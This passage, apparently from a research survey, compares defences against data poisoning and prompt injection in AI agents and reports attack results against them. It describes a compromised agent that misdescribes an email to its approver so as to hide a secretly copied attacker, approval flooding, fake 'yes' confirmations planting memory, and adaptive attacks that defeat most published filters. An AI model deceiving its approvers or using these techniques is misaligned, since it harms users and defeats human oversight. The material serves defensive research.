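CAPTURE is designed to assess whether a claim is authentic. Other defences restrict what each source may report, limit how much any evidence can influence the system, or rely on evidence that outsiders cannot easily supply.

| Approach | How it works | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and prior expectations | Removes content that goes beyond what its source should report | Nothing, if a language model makes the judgement | Someone must specify what each source may report |
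| Certified limits on poisoning | Reduces how far each data point can move the system | A maximum average harm, under stated assumptions | Less accurate learning even without an attack |
| Trusted data | Learns only from channels that outsiders cannot write to | As much as the security of those channels allows | Ignores useful evidence from elsewhere |
| Human confirmation | Asks a person before accepting an important change | Only that a person answered, unless the question is accurate and secure | Time and attention |

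### Checking what a source is entitled to report

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an agent ordering from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant is rated 3.9 and its rival 4.5. The lower-rated restaurant controls its own descriptive tags, so it adds one claiming that its rating is now 4.9. The tag gives no instruction, but if the agent believes the claim, it has a good reason to order there. A guard that only checks whether the order fits the user's request may therefore approve it.

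PIPES checks information before the agent reads it. It splits each tool response into parts, such as individual fields or emails, and a language model checks that each part contains the kind of information expected there and does not contradict a more trusted source. The false rating fails both checks, because tags should describe the food and the platform's own record gives a different rating. In the experiments, PIPES removed the parts that failed and passed the rest to the agent.

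For structured data, Kariyappa and colleagues wrote the expectations in advance. An email could be about almost anything, so PIPES derives the expectations for emails from the agent's recent actions. If the agent has opened an inbox to find a login code from a particular company, the expected content is a code from that company.

The PIPES defence was tested on simulated shopping, delivery, travel and office tasks. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each task and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. PIPES reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% with Gemma 4 31B as the agent, and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna, which was harder to mislead. Neither agent became less useful on average. In the delivery and booking tasks, a guard that only reviewed Gemma's actions still let 29% to 50% of attacks succeed.

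These are strong results for an adaptive test, but the attacker controlled only one part of one response, and none of the tests involved learning a user's preferences. PIPES would probably remove a product page's claim about what its reader likes, since such pages should describe products. It would not screen the same claim if the user pasted it into a message, because it checks only tool responses.

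PIPES also does not check whether information is true. It accepts a false report from the expected source unless something more trusted contradicts it. PIPES would not catch the planted letters either, because a camera's report of a letter in the recycling is accurate and comes from the expected source.

### Proving a limit on the damage

Another approach accepts that some false evidence will get through and limits its effect. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that update themselves after every new data point. An attacker has a fixed probability of supplying each point. The attacker can see everything the system has learned and adapt each point accordingly, but only within a permitted range.

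In a simplified example, an assistant estimates how long people want its answers to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest ratings average 0.2, and an attacker who controls 5% of ratings always gives 1. In the long run, the estimate averages 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, so the attacker moves it by 0.04. Capping ratings at 1 limits the effect of extreme values, as the median does in MedBN.

The developer can reduce the attacker's effect by pulling the estimate toward a default of 0. If this divides every long-run estimate by 1.25, the attacker moves the estimate by 0.032 instead of 0.04. But without an attack, the estimate would be 0.16 instead of 0.2. This is a poor trade-off, because the defence introduces an error of 0.04 even when nobody attacks and reduces the attacker's effect by only 0.008. Bose and colleagues choose the strength of such defences by weighing normal performance against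 worst-case performance.

Real learning systems are harder to analyse because the attacker can prepare the ground for later damage. Let θ be what the system has learned so far, ℓ(θ) the current harm, z the attacker's next point and θ′ the result of the next update. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function λ, the average harm over time is at most

max over θ and z of { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }

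One can think of λ as a score for how much future harm a situation makes possible. The expression adds the current harm to the expected change in that score. Over a long period, the increases and decreases in λ cancel out, leaving only the average harm. A well-chosen λ gives a tighter limit.

They calculated certified limits on the damage poisoning can do when estimating averages and training simple linear classifiers, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They also applied the method to a linear reward model that scored how helpful and correct a chatbot's answers were. In the image-classification tests, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit. They did not test the large neural networks used as reward models for most chatbots, which they left to future work.

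The guarantee also depends on the attacker's share staying small, so it suits a service that learns from thousands of raters better than a robot in one household. If a visitor supplies all three letters the robot learns from, limiting the attacker to a permitted range does not help. Protection for fixed collections of human comparisons has gaps too. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), earlier work on protecting them mostly addressed random errors and changes in the data, not deliberate attacks.

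### Trusted data and its weak point

A system can avoid many of these problems by learning preferences only from data that outsiders cannot change. AuthGuard-R's signed missions do this for a robot's tasks, but the robot loses whatever it might have learned by watching.

The defence also depends on labelling sources correctly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such systems trust whatever the user enters. If someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text, the system labels it wrongly. The same weakness raised the provenance filter's failure rate to 43.6%.

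Combining trusted and untrusted evidence may be more practical. A robot could use what it sees in the hall to decide whether to ask its owner about letters, but change its goal only after the owner answers directly. The question would then be an obvious target for an attacker.

### How to attack a confirmation

An attacker could change what the question says. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) studies agents that ask for permission before sending money, deleting files or emailing outsiders. In one example, a compromised agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in an attacker. The agent describes the email accurately except for the extra recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when shown this description, but all refused when shown a summary that separate, trusted software had produced from the actual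 email.

Across a wider set of attacks, the 15 models caught 30% without trusted summaries and 98% with them. The models refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The success rate of attacks using a false description fell from 54% to 3% when a simulated approver compared the summary with the user's task. No people took part, so these figures do not measure how often a real user would notice an attack.

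If a web page plants the claim that a user prefers short answers, an assistant that asks "Do you still want short answers?" has already accepted that claim. It would be better for the assistant to tell the user that a web page attributed this preference to them and ask whether that is correct. Software outside the attacker's reach should supply the page's name, because a language model that has read the planted text might describe the page misleadingly.

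An attacker could also treat a person's answer as approval for something the person did not mean to approve. Dash and colleagues tested attacks that waited for the user to say something like "yes" in normal conversation, then took it as permission to store the attacker's text. These attacks got harmful content into memory 67.9% of the time with OpenClaw and 76.0% with Hermes. To prevent this, a confirmation should apply only to the exact preference the person saw, and only once. Kodathala and colleagues found that agent software often lacks this protection. In four of the eight systems where they could check, the action could change after someone had approved it.

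Flooding a person with approval requests may work even when every request is accurate. In tests with a simulated human approver, flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against Kodathala and colleagues' own defence, which limits the rate of requests. None of the seven existing systems they could test for flooding limited it within a single run. Adding a second device, such as a phone, gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the same computer.

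Suppose again, as in the earlier example, that planted and genuine claims are equally common, each question adds a loss of 0.1, and users wrongly deny 5% of genuine changes. Asking every time is no longer worthwhile once users confirm more than 55% of planted claims, because the total loss then exceeds 0.4. Flooding could lower this threshold by making each question more burdensome.

Finally, the attacker may try to keep the system from asking for confirmation, as CAPTURE's adaptive attacker did by choosing wording that made the gate less likely to ask. A developer could require confirmation for every change to an important preference, however confident the system is. This would prevent that attack but could make flooding easier.

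### Do other defences survive adaptive attacks?

Like CAPTURE, other defences have lost security under adaptive attacks. Researchers have tested these attacks most thoroughly on defences against prompt injection, which mainly aim to prevent hijacked commands. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The reported attack success rates for most of these were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

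More recent tests have found similar weaknesses. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used misleading web pages to attack agents that browse on a user's behalf. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 10 defence set-ups for one type of agent and 11 for another. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attacks on one small model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time.

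Defences that enforce rules outside the model have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when a filter in ordinary software checked each answer before the user received it.

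Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which uses fixed rules to decide which actions an agent may take. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handmade attack, so a stronger attacker might do better.

These successes may not carry over to inferred goals. Software can search an answer for a known secret or block a forbidden payment, but a false belief about a user often leads to actions that the rules allow, such as recommending a different weather service because of a planted preference.

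Planted preferences can also be harder to detect than planted commands. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors on attacks against agents' memory. The best detector caught 84.4% of attacks that contained telltale instructions or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. Adapting that detector to memory attacks did not help. The researchers recommend checking information when an agent tries to store it and recording where it came from, so that the agent can later give less weight to entries from untrusted sources.
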